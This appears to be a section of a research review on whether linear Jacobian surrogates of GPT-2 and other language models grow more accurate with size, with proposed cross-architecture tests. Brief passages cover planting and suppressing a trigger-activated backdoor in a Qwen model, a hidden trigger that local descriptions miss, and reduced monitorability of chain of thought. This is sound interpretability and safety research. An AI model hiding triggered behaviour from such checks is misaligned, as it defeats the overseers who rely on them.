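Counting a network's mechanisms instead of its tasks would treat a single rule for addition as one mechanism rather than 10,000 separate tasks. Larger Pythia models have more varied copying circuits, which may mean that the number of mechanisms grows with model size, but researchers haven't agreed on how to decide when two circuits count as one mechanism.

The variation of Jacobians is closer to what the surrogates describe. A researcher could compute surrogates for many prompts and group the prompts that a single surrogate describes well enough. The number of groups would measure global complexity. Skifstad and colleagues compared Jacobians between prompts but report no trend with size.

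Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that greater width stabilises the Jacobians, which would explain their result. If width also makes the Jacobians of different prompts more alike, a larger model would need fewer groups and would be simpler by this measure. The claim about local accuracy would then be true, but the claim about global complexity would be false. If instead each region becomes smoother while the regions differ more from one another, both claims would be true. The GPT-2 correlations cannot distinguish these cases because they compare averages over many prompts.

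### How many surrogates equal a whole model

The surrogate for one prompt in GPT-2-large contains about 37,000 numbers (36 matrices of 32 × 32). The column bₖ adds no numbers because it is the first column of Aₖ. The table shows how many prompts it takes for their separate surrogates to contain as many numbers as the model.

| Model | Parameters | Numbers per surrogate | Surrogates that equal the model in size |
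|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 12,288 | 10,100 |
| GPT-2-medium | 355 million | 24,576 | 14,400 |
| GPT-2-large | 774 million | 36,864 | 21,000 |

The surrogate gets longer as the model grows, but its size relative to the model falls. This follows from fixing the order at 32 and would be true even if the surrogates were useless.

A language model has to handle far more than 21,000 prompts. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion prompts of just two tokens. Storing one surrogate for each would take about 120,000 times as many numbers as GPT-2-large has parameters. These surrogates would also do much less than the model, since each predicts only how small pushes change a single score.

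Local accuracy gives a short global account only if many prompts can share a surrogate or a simple rule can predict the surrogate from the prompt. The two-number layer from the earlier sections has such a rule, because its Jacobian at any input (x, y) has the rows (1 + ½y, ½x) and (x, 1). The chain of 1,000 straight segments with irregular slopes has no such rule, so a full account has to list every slope. Both functions have accurate linear descriptions for small enough steps almost everywhere, so local accuracy does not show whether a function has a short global description.

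GPT-2 could resemble either one. All prompts in a task already share the same directions, which take about 1.5 million numbers to store in GPT-2-large. But Nettasinghe and Joseph do not report how well a single set of matrices would work for all of a task's prompts.

Suppose the matrices for all prompts were mixtures of 50 templates. The templates would take 1.8 million numbers, or 0.24% of the model's parameters, and each prompt would need only 50 more to specify its mixture. But getting those 50 numbers for a new text would still require a rule, which could be as complicated as the network. One such rule is to run GPT-2-large on the text and differentiate the network. The network is therefore a compact way to produce all its own surrogates, but that doesn't make it easier to understand.

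### Four views on scale and opacity

Global complexity and opacity can change separately, because the length of a description doesn't determine whether it is readable. Opacity here concerns a model's internals. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a different kind of opacity when it said that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out) had become harder to monitor. Researchers disagree about how scale affects a model's internals.

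The common view is that larger neural networks are more opaque. In an exchange quoted in *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?*, an online forum post, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda says that one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones. Researchers have likewise worked out attention circuits in very small models but explained only fragments of large ones. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a sceptic argues that current work fails to explain much of models' performance. That complaint supports the common view only if the unexplained part grows with model size.

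Others think architecture matters more than size. Venkatesh argues this from his comparison of circuits in Pythia and Qwen2.5. Singh, despite his remark about large models, scores the interpretability of attention methods in his survey without considering model size. On a scale from 1 to 10, he gives 6 to standard attention, 7 to Longformer, which limits most attention to a local window, and 5 to Reformer, which uses hashing to choose the tokens to compare.

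These scores are weak evidence. Singh assigned them by himself and writes that they mainly reflect which tools exist for each architecture. When he varied his scores by up to one point, a method's overall rank moved by more than one place in 67–70% of trials on average. He also gives grouped-query attention a 6, the same as standard attention, although Venkatesh attributes a large difference in circuits to it.

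A more optimistic view is that much of what researchers learn about small models remains true of large ones. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), of the AI company Martian, propose in *Position* that laboratories be required to release small versions of their largest models, with 0.5–5% of the parameters, for outsiders to study. They cite experiments in which steering vectors transferred between models. In one, researchers planted a hidden behaviour, activated by a trigger, in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and found a vector that suppressed it. After a learned translation, the vector also worked in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, where the trigger's success rate fell from nearly 100% to under 5%. In another, a vector from GPT-2-large reduced toxic output in GPT-2-XL by 20–25%, the same reduction as in GPT-2-large.

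These experiments show that some concepts have matching directions in models of different sizes. Upadhyay and colleagues expect the same to hold at 70 or 700 billion parameters, but the steering experiments used far smaller models. The results on rare tasks also suggest a limit to the proposal. If a small version misses the rarest tasks, outsiders cannot use it to study behaviours that only the large model has. Training the small version to imitate the large one might give it some of these behaviours, since Huang and colleagues note that further training can teach small models tasks they had missed.

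### Olah's conjecture

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI, suggested that as models get stronger, they first become harder to interpret and then easier. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post by Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), describes this idea as a curve of interpretability against model strength. In this account, very simple models such as linear regression are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the right concepts and use muddled substitutes. Concepts become crisper as models approach human performance. Beyond that level they stay crisp but become alien to people, so interpretability falls again. Olah commented that the post was a fairly accurate account of his views.

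Olah also held that people could in principle translate a whole network into code they understand. According to *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he thought this code might be as large as the entire Linux kernel. The network would then be complex but not opaque, because people could read the code despite its size. The translation would also have to meet a higher standard than local accuracy. Gabriel Goh, a member of Olah's team, explained that the translated network should be able to replace the original with no loss of accuracy, and that the team was not interested in interpretable approximations.

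The evidence for the curve came mostly from image models. Olah had found InceptionV1 more interpretable than AlexNet, an older and less accurate classifier. Daniel Filan objected in a later review of the post that the concepts in such models only appear close to human ones, because nobody had worked out how the networks construct them. He added that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover from a network, just as neuroscientists struggle to read familiar human concepts from the wiring of a brain.

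The later forum post's author asked whether the dip, which the post calls the valley of confused abstractions, exists in language models, and had imagined GPT-2 near the bottom and much larger models further along. Nanda doubted that the valley exists for language, because tiny transformers are fairly easy to interpret while tiny image models are hard. The author replied that this fits the curve if today's large models have not yet left the valley.

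Olah answered that he had drawn the graph for a talk in about 2017 and that people should not take it too seriously. He still saw some sign of a dip among image classifiers. He said that a model with no hidden layer that recognises handwritten digits is easy to understand, a model with one hidden layer is very hard, and larger convolutional models, AlexNet and InceptionV1 are progressively clearer. He called these observations unsystematic and listed other possible causes. The less interpretable models may have overfitted their data, the later ones may have less superposition, or the pattern may be limited to vision models. For language models, he thought superposition was the main factor.

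Zimmermann and colleagues tested the rising part of the curve more carefully and found that none of their nine image models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), the last model on Olah's list and the starting point of their comparison. This result is consistent with the conjecture if the newer models have already passed the human level on their task. But a curve that falls, rises and falls again can fit almost any data unless someone specifies the turning points in advance.

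A commenter suggested that the curve might describe the total amount of a model's capability that people can interpret, even if the interpretable share keeps falling. Both sides could then be right about different quantities. The recurring neurons that Dravid and colleagues found fit this suggestion, because larger models had more of them but they made up a smaller share of all neurons. For safety, the share probably matters more, since the unexplained part can still cause harm.

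Olah's curve concerns whether people can understand the concepts in a model, while the surrogate's accuracy concerns prediction. The GPT-2 result therefore need not be a climb out of the valley, although Nettasinghe and Joseph's suggestion that larger models have better-formed concept directions resembles Olah's idea of crisper concepts. Of the surrogate's 32 directions, 31 need not mean anything to anyone, and its accuracy could keep improving while the model's concepts became more alien.

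### What local accuracy would help with

An accurate surrogate can show which layers to intervene on. In GPT-2-large, the best layers depended on the task. For some tasks the gain rose almost steadily towards the last layers, while for others a broad range of middle and late layers worked about equally well. Spreading a push equally over all layers often took two to five times as much energy as following the schedule computed from the surrogate, and pushing only at the last layer often took about ten times as much.

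However, someone with access to the network could get the same schedule without a surrogate. Backpropagation, the method used to compute gradients in training, gives the gradient of the final score with respect to the last token's vector at all 36 layers in a single backward pass. Multiplying each gradient by the concept direction gives the exact gain for a small push at that layer, and the lowest-energy schedule depends only on these gains. The surrogate adds evidence that a few directions carry most of the effect, so a controller that monitors the model as it runs could track 32 numbers per layer instead of 1,280.

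Local accuracy is much less useful for finding unknown behaviours. To build the surrogate, researchers need a concept and two sets of labelled texts, so they must already know what they are looking for. Accuracy around ordinary inputs also reveals little about what happens elsewhere. Suppose a network's score is

score = x + 100 × max(0, t − 5)

where t measures how strongly the text resembles a secret trigger. Around t = 0, the score does not depend on t at all, and the linear description is exact for any push on t up to 5. At t = 6 the score is 100 higher. Nothing in the local description hints at this, and it would be equally accurate if the trigger did not exist.

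Researchers could look for such behaviours by building surrogates on many inputs, but rare inputs are easy to miss. A random sample of 400 texts has a 37% chance of containing no example of a behaviour that appears on 0.25% of texts, the frequency of the rarest task in the toy experiment. For a behaviour that appears on one text in a million, the chance is 99.96%. Larger models learn more rare tasks, so they may have more such behaviours even if every surrogate becomes more accurate.

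Olah has written that he worries much more about explanations that hold only on a narrow range of inputs than about incomplete global ones. In early work at Anthropic, he studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic expressions, and quickly found several patterns. When he returned to the full range of training text, his explanation no longer held, because the components he had identified often mainly did other things.

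He compares the difference to two ways of describing how proteins compete to bind. A global account lists how strongly each protein binds, and a local one lists which proteins block which others in practice. Suppose protein A binds with strength 5 and protein B with strength 3, so A blocks B. If a drug halves A's strength to 2.5, the list of strengths correctly predicts that B will now block A, but the list of observed blockings still has A blocking B. A surrogate is like the local list because its matrices record how the network responds near one prompt, but not why the response would change on another.

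As a model generates a long text, it moves away from its starting prompt even when nobody changes the input. The surrogate describes only one pass through the layers, so once a push changes the next word, the model continues from a different text and the original surrogate no longer applies. Recomputing the surrogate after every word would keep it locally accurate, but would require running the full model each time, so it couldn't predict the text in advance. Small errors also accumulate. A description that predicted each next token correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would predict an entire 500-token answer correctly less than 1% of the time.

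## Tests across architectures that could settle the question

A linear surrogate of order 32 works best on the largest of three GPT-2 models, but results from GPT-2 alone cannot show why. Nettasinghe and Joseph suggest that if the trend extends to other families, researchers could use the surrogate's accuracy to compare architectures and training methods. Existing open models and a few cheap training runs would be enough to find out. Nobody appears to have published such a study, so the tests below are proposals, except where a study is named.

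### Rival explanations

The GPT-2 trend has three main explanations:

- Learned regularity: training makes the internal responses of larger models more regular.
- Mechanical effect: greater width or depth, or a push that is small next to a longer vector, improves the score whatever the network has learned.
- GPT-2 only: the trend comes from how OpenAI trained this family, or from an unusual GPT-2-large.

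| Test | Learned regularity | Mechanical effect | GPT-2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Error does not fall with size | Error falls with size | Error does not fall with size |
| Pushes scaled to the stream's length | Trend remains | Trend disappears if push size caused it | Trend remains in GPT-2 |
| Checkpoints during training | Larger models pull ahead as training goes on | Larger models are ahead from the start | Families differ |
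| Equal size, different shape | Similar error | Error depends on width or depth | No prediction |
| GPT-2 retrained with new seeds | Similar scores | Similar scores | Scores may vary widely |
| Other families | Error falls with size in most | Error falls where width or depth grows | No common order |

More than one explanation can be true, and poor tuning could also look like an effect of size. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained language models with randomly chosen hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. Only 7.9% of the configurations with 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% of those with 134 million. If a laboratory uses one recipe for every size, its smallest models are the most likely to be badly tuned, and their surrogates might be less accurate as a result.

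### Transformers to test

Two research groups have released models that suit these comparisons. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained transformers of many shapes for *Gemstones* (2025), and van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues retrained the smaller Pythia models with new random seeds for *PolyPythias* (2025).

| Models | Sizes | Useful property |
|---|---|---|
| Gemstones | 22 models, 50 million to 2 billion | 11 widths (256–3,072) and 18 depths (3–80) |
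| PolyPythias | 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million | 10 training runs per size |
| Pythia | 10 models, 14 million to 12 billion | Same data, with 154 checkpoints each, including the random starting weights |

When McLeish and colleagues plot width against depth, most well-known models lie close to a single line. Adding the Qwen2.5 and Gemma families would therefore show whether the trend is general but would do little to separate the effects of width and depth. The Gemstones can separate them because they include models of similar size but very different shape. The number of parameters in a transformer's layers is roughly proportional to width² × depth. Two extreme Gemstone shapes, 50 layers of width 1,536 and 12 layers of width 3,072, differ by only 4% on this measure. If only the number of parameters matters, the surrogates for both models should have about the same error. If the error falls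 as 1/√width, it should be 29% lower in the wider model. If it falls as 1/√depth, it should be 51% lower in the deeper one.

With all 22 models, researchers could fit

log(error) = a + b log(width) + c log(depth)

If only the number of parameters matters, b should be twice c. Liu and colleagues separated the effects of width and depth on loss in a similar way, but they used the Chinchilla data, where width and depth grow together more closely.

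Differences in training complicate comparisons among the Gemstones. Each model was trained on 350 billion tokens, which is 7,000 per parameter for the smallest models and 175 for the largest. Researchers can correct for this by using earlier checkpoints of the smaller models, since there is one every 2 billion tokens. A model with 50 million parameters reaches 175 tokens per parameter after 8.75 billion tokens. Some of the widest models also had sudden spikes in their loss, which McLeish and colleagues fixed by going back to earlier checkpoints and adjusting the learning rate. They also trained every model for 100 billion tokens at half the learning rate, so researchers can check whether the trend depends on it. The weights are public on Hugging Face.

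PolyPythias shows how much two networks can differ when only the seed changes. Each seed sets the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. On multiple-choice questions, runs of the same size agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had loss spikes and were outliers in accuracy. Researchers should decide before a study whether to exclude such runs. They should also examine more than the final checkpoint, because accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 in all sizes except the largest.

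Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten GPT-2 runs that another group trained in 2021, at 124 and 355 million parameters. If the surrogate's Pearson correlation varies by more than 0.06 between runs of one size, the published difference between GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium could be due to chance. The larger jump came with GPT-2-large, but no repeated runs of that size seem to exist. According to a conference poster by Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, the repeated GPT-2 models trained for 400,000 steps of about half a million tokens, or 200 billion tokens in all. Training GPT-2-large on that many tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁰ operations, at the usual estimate of 6 operations per parameter per token. An H100 chip running at 400 trillion operations per second would need about 650 hours, which would cost about $1,300 at the $2 an hour that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) assume in *Olmo 3*. A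 small laboratory could therefore afford to train several new GPT-2-large networks.

The OLMo models extend the test to larger sizes. Olmo 3 comes with all its intermediate checkpoints, but only at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and with two sizes the results would fall in the expected order half the time by chance. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes an earlier release with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, also with checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues also trained Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model further in several ways, such as to reason step by step or to follow instructions. If the surrogate's error varies as much among these versions as it does between 7 and 32 billion parameters, training matters at least as much as size.

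### What to measure

Researchers should compute three gain curves for each prompt. Backpropagation gives the exact gains for an infinitesimal push, the surrogate gives the predicted gains, and running the full model with a finite push gives the measured gains. The first two curves differ only because the surrogate discards dimensions, while the first and third differ only because the push is finite. Comparing the curves within each prompt removes the differences between prompts that affect the published correlations.

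The main score should be the relative error for a single prompt:

E = Σ |predicted gain − measured gain| / Σ |measured gain|

Both sums run over the layers. A study should report the median of E and its value for the worst tenth of prompts, alongside the two correlations from the GPT-2 experiment.

The size of the push should be a fixed fraction of the length of the last token's vector at that layer, for example 0.1%, 1% and 10%. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) found that activation vectors differ considerably in length between models and that steering vectors of equal length do not have equal effects.

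Researchers can find where linearity fails by increasing a push in one direction until the true response differs from the Jacobian's prediction by 10%. In the two-number layer from the earlier sections, adding 0.5 to both coordinates of the input (1, 2) gives an error of about 10%. This push has a length of 0.71 and the input has a length of 2.24, so linearity fails in this direction at about 32% of the input's length. The push has to be one-sided because measuring on both sides cancels the squared terms.

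The reduced order should be 32 in one set of runs and proportional to width in another. An order of one twenty-fourth of the width would be 32 for GPT-2, 53 for GPT-2-large and 128 for the widest Gemstones. A fixed order of 32 could favour shallow models, because their averaged pushes span fewer directions, so some runs should also use an order larger than the number of layers.

A surrogate should also beat a trivial prediction. The simplest assumes that every layer passes the push on unchanged. Another uses the model's average gain curve from other tasks. The surrogate's improvement over such a baseline is

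skill = 1 − (surrogate's error / baseline's error)

For example, suppose the surrogate has an error of 30% and the baseline 90% in a small model, while in a large model the surrogate has an error of 5% and the baseline 6%. The surrogate is more accurate in the large model, but its skill there is only 0.17, compared with 0.67 in the small model. The large model is easier to predict mainly because its layers barely change the push.

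Untrained controls need this baseline too. In the untrained OLMo 3 model, Fernando and Guitchounts found that the Jacobians of all layers after the first were nearly symmetric, with eigenvalues close to 1. Such a matrix is close to the identity, so the trivial prediction would probably work very well. An untrained model could therefore have a lower error than a trained one, but the difference would not measure learned regularity. Depth can strengthen this effect in the Gemstones, because their developers gave later layers smaller starting weights. In an 80-layer model, the attention and MLP projections in the last layer start at about one-ninth the size of those in the first. Researchers could create the control by drawing new random weights from the published rule for starting weights.

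For the review prompts, researchers would have to leave out the concept direction before the first layer in Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma. These models handle position inside attention instead of adding a position vector at the start. Because the prompts all end in the same token, that token's vector before the first layer is identical in both classes, so the difference between the class averages is zero and has no direction. GPT-2 does add a position vector, so its averages can differ before the first layer, but only because the reviews differ in length.

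Small models may also represent a concept less clearly. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal vectors. For meaning-related tasks such as sentiment, the probes' description length relative to random representations was 5–10 percentage points lower in models above 100 million parameters. A comparison should therefore include a subset of concepts that a linear classifier can recognise about equally well in every model. Repeating the test with random directions would show whether any trend depends on the concepts.

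### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Barez and colleagues note that this design creates technical problems for mechanistic analysis. It also makes scale ambiguous. The model in *OLMoE* (2024) has about 7 billion parameters, but only about 1 billion are active for each token. Comparing it with the ordinary OLMo models of 1 and 7 billion parameters could indicate whether a surrogate's accuracy depends on active or total parameters, although differences in training data would weaken the comparison.

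We can still use the depth dynamics to follow the last token's vector from layer to layer, but switching between experts puts jumps in the map between layers. Suppose the residual stream is a single number x. Expert A adds 0.5x when x is below 1, and expert B adds 0.2x otherwise. At x = 0.95 the output is 1.425 and the Jacobian is 1.5. A push of 0.04 raises the output by 0.06, as the Jacobian predicts. A push of 0.1 activates expert B, and the output falls to 1.26 instead of rising to the predicted 1.575. Estimating the gain from pushes of 0.1 in both directions gives −0.075, which is also far from 1.5. Real routers usually combine several experts, but replacing one of them can still cause a jump.

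A workable surrogate would keep the router's choice of experts fixed but include how a push changes the weights on their outputs. Researchers would then report the surrogate's error when the choice stays the same and the share of pushes that change the choice. They can estimate in advance how large a push must be to change it. If the selected expert's router score leads the next one by 0.05, and a push reduces this lead by 0.5 per unit, the router switches experts at a push of 0.1. More experts create more boundaries where the choice switches, so the range over which a surrogate works could shrink as total parameters grow, even if each expert is very regular.

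### State-space and other recurrent models

State-space models such as Mamba replace attention with a memory of fixed size in each layer, which the layer updates at every token. With s for the memory and x for the input from the current token t, the update and the output y are

sₜ = Aₜsₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜsₜ

In Mamba, the matrices A, B and C depend on the current token, so the layer can keep or discard information selectively. Each layer also mixes neighbouring tokens through a convolution. RWKV, another recurrent design, uses a form of linear attention.

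Several researchers have applied tools developed for transformers to these models. Paulo and colleagues steered Mamba and RWKV with a method that works in transformers. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and 0.2 in BTLM, a transformer of similar size with the same pretraining data. They also trained a linear map with a constant term at each layer to predict the model's final output from that layer's vector. As in transformers, the predictions improved steadily with depth. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) reports initial evidence that circuit methods work in a 370-million-parameter model. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that steered Mamba models consistently outperformed unsteered ones. These results show that the tools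 work, but not whether local descriptions become more accurate with size.

Mamba's layers add their output to a residual stream, as a transformer's do, so the basic surrogate needs little change. Researchers would hold fixed everything that the layer receives from earlier tokens, including the memory and the inputs to the convolution, and differentiate with respect to the last token's vector. For example, suppose a layer with a one-number stream and memory computes

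s = (1 − x)m + x

x′ = x + s

where m is the memory from earlier tokens. The Jacobian for x is 2 − m, which is 2 for an empty memory and −1 for m = 3. The surrogate therefore has to be specific to the prompt, as it is in GPT-2.

That definition covers only the prediction made at the last token. A push also changes the memory, which affects later tokens, so a surrogate for longer texts would have to track changes from layer to layer and from token to token. Its state would include the memory of every layer as well as the residual stream. In a transformer, the keys and values that later tokens attend to would play a similar role to the memory. The reduced order should count the dimensions of both the memory and the residual stream, because otherwise Mamba would get a larger description than a transformer at the same nominal order.

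Paulo and colleagues also steered the memory directly. Steering the memory and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller effect than the sum of the two. They suggest this is because steering the stream already changes the memory. But in a linear system, the two effects would still add up. The shortfall suggests that the steering was too strong for a linear description, or that the measured probabilities were levelling off. Repeating the experiment with weaker steering and an unbounded score would be a simple test of the surrogate.

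Circuit-style comparisons will be harder. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) rewrites Mamba's layers as a form of attention and finds that they contain about a thousand times as many attention matrices as transformer layers do. A local replacement model that copied all these matrices from the original model would leave much more of the computation unexplained than it does for a transformer.

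Mamba and Pythia allow a fairly close comparison of scale because the Mamba models with 370 million, 790 million, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters were trained on the Pile, the same dataset as Pythia. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) allows a stricter comparison at one size because it includes small Pythia, Mamba and RWKV models with identical training data and six seeds each. It found that all three types pass through similar phases of behaviour during training. However, the matched models were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. The Pythia models in van der Wal and colleagues' study were only beginning to give non-random answers at that stage, so the matched models may represent few of the required concepts.

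### Chance and the number of families

Results for three model sizes would rise with size by chance one time in six, so they would rise in all of four independent families one time in 6⁴, or 1,296. The hypothesis came from GPT-2 results, so GPT-2 should not count as one of the four. If only three new families are tested, the probability that all three rise by chance is one in 216. If four new families are tested, the probability that at least three rise by chance is 21 in 1,296, or 1.6%.

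These figures assume that researchers choose the sizes in advance. There are ten ways to pick three sizes from a family of five, and some of those sets may show a rise even if the whole family shows no trend. Using all five sizes removes this choice and lowers the probability of a perfect order by chance to one in 120. Choosing among measures creates the same problem. If a study tries six measures and reports the best, the chance that at least one rises in all four families could be as high as 6 in 1,296.

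Results from different models may also not be independent. Pythia and the Mamba models share a dataset, so an oddity in the data could affect both. A reasonable set would be Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma and OLMo 2, which come from four different developers. The four review tasks may not be independent either, so they should count as one concept.

The order also doesn't show how large the differences are, but repeating the runs with different seeds helps measure them. Suppose the score of a single run varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05. With one run at each size, the difference between two sizes has a standard error of 0.07, so a true difference of 0.06 would be too small to detect reliably. With ten runs each, the standard error falls to 0.022, and the same difference would be more than twice as large as the error. If the two sizes did not differ, the probability that all ten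 runs of the larger model would beat all ten of the smaller one is one in 184,756. Such a result would establish that those two sizes differ, but not why.

### Which results would count

The claim would be confirmed for transformers if, at order 32 and with pushes scaled to the stream, the median error on single prompts fell steadily with size in at least three of the four new families. The drop should also meet a minimum, such as a quarter from the smallest model to the largest, so that tiny differences don't count. The trend could be attributed to training only if the surrogate's skill over the trivial baseline also rose with size in trained models but not in untrained ones.

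Some results would narrow the claim. If the error fell only when the order grew with width, the claim would hold only in its proportional reading. If the trend appeared only in curves averaged over many prompts, the surrogate would be useful for choosing layers in general but not for predicting a single response. If the trend appeared in transformers but not in Mamba, that would link it to attention or another part of the transformer's design.

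If untrained networks showed the same trend, the explanation that training causes it would fail, but the surrogate would still be more accurate in larger models and just as useful for prediction. The general claim would fail if error did not fall consistently as models in the new families grew, or if the fall disappeared when the pushes were kept at the same relative size. If several newly trained GPT-2-large networks scored around 0.8, the published value of 0.997 would look like an accident of one network.

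### Circuits and features in the same models

Even a clear result for linear surrogates would not settle the question for circuits. Suppose 1,000 attention heads contribute equally to one direction in the residual stream. A surrogate of order 1 could describe their combined response exactly, yet a circuit that reproduces 80% of it would need 800 heads. Conversely, one head could perform a task alone but switch on abruptly at a threshold. The circuit would be tiny, but a linear surrogate would fail once a push crossed the threshold.

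The best test would apply several methods to the same networks, such as the five Pythia models in which Bayat Makou and colleagues counted circuit edges. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which differ mainly in width, had copying circuits of nearly equal size. If the surrogate's error were much lower in Pythia-1.4B, extra width would make the response to small pushes easier to describe without making the circuit smaller.

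For features, researchers could train sparse autoencoders on each model with the same dictionary size and number of active features. They would then push activations along individual features and test how well the other features' activations predict the change in the output. People would also have to judge whether the features make sense.
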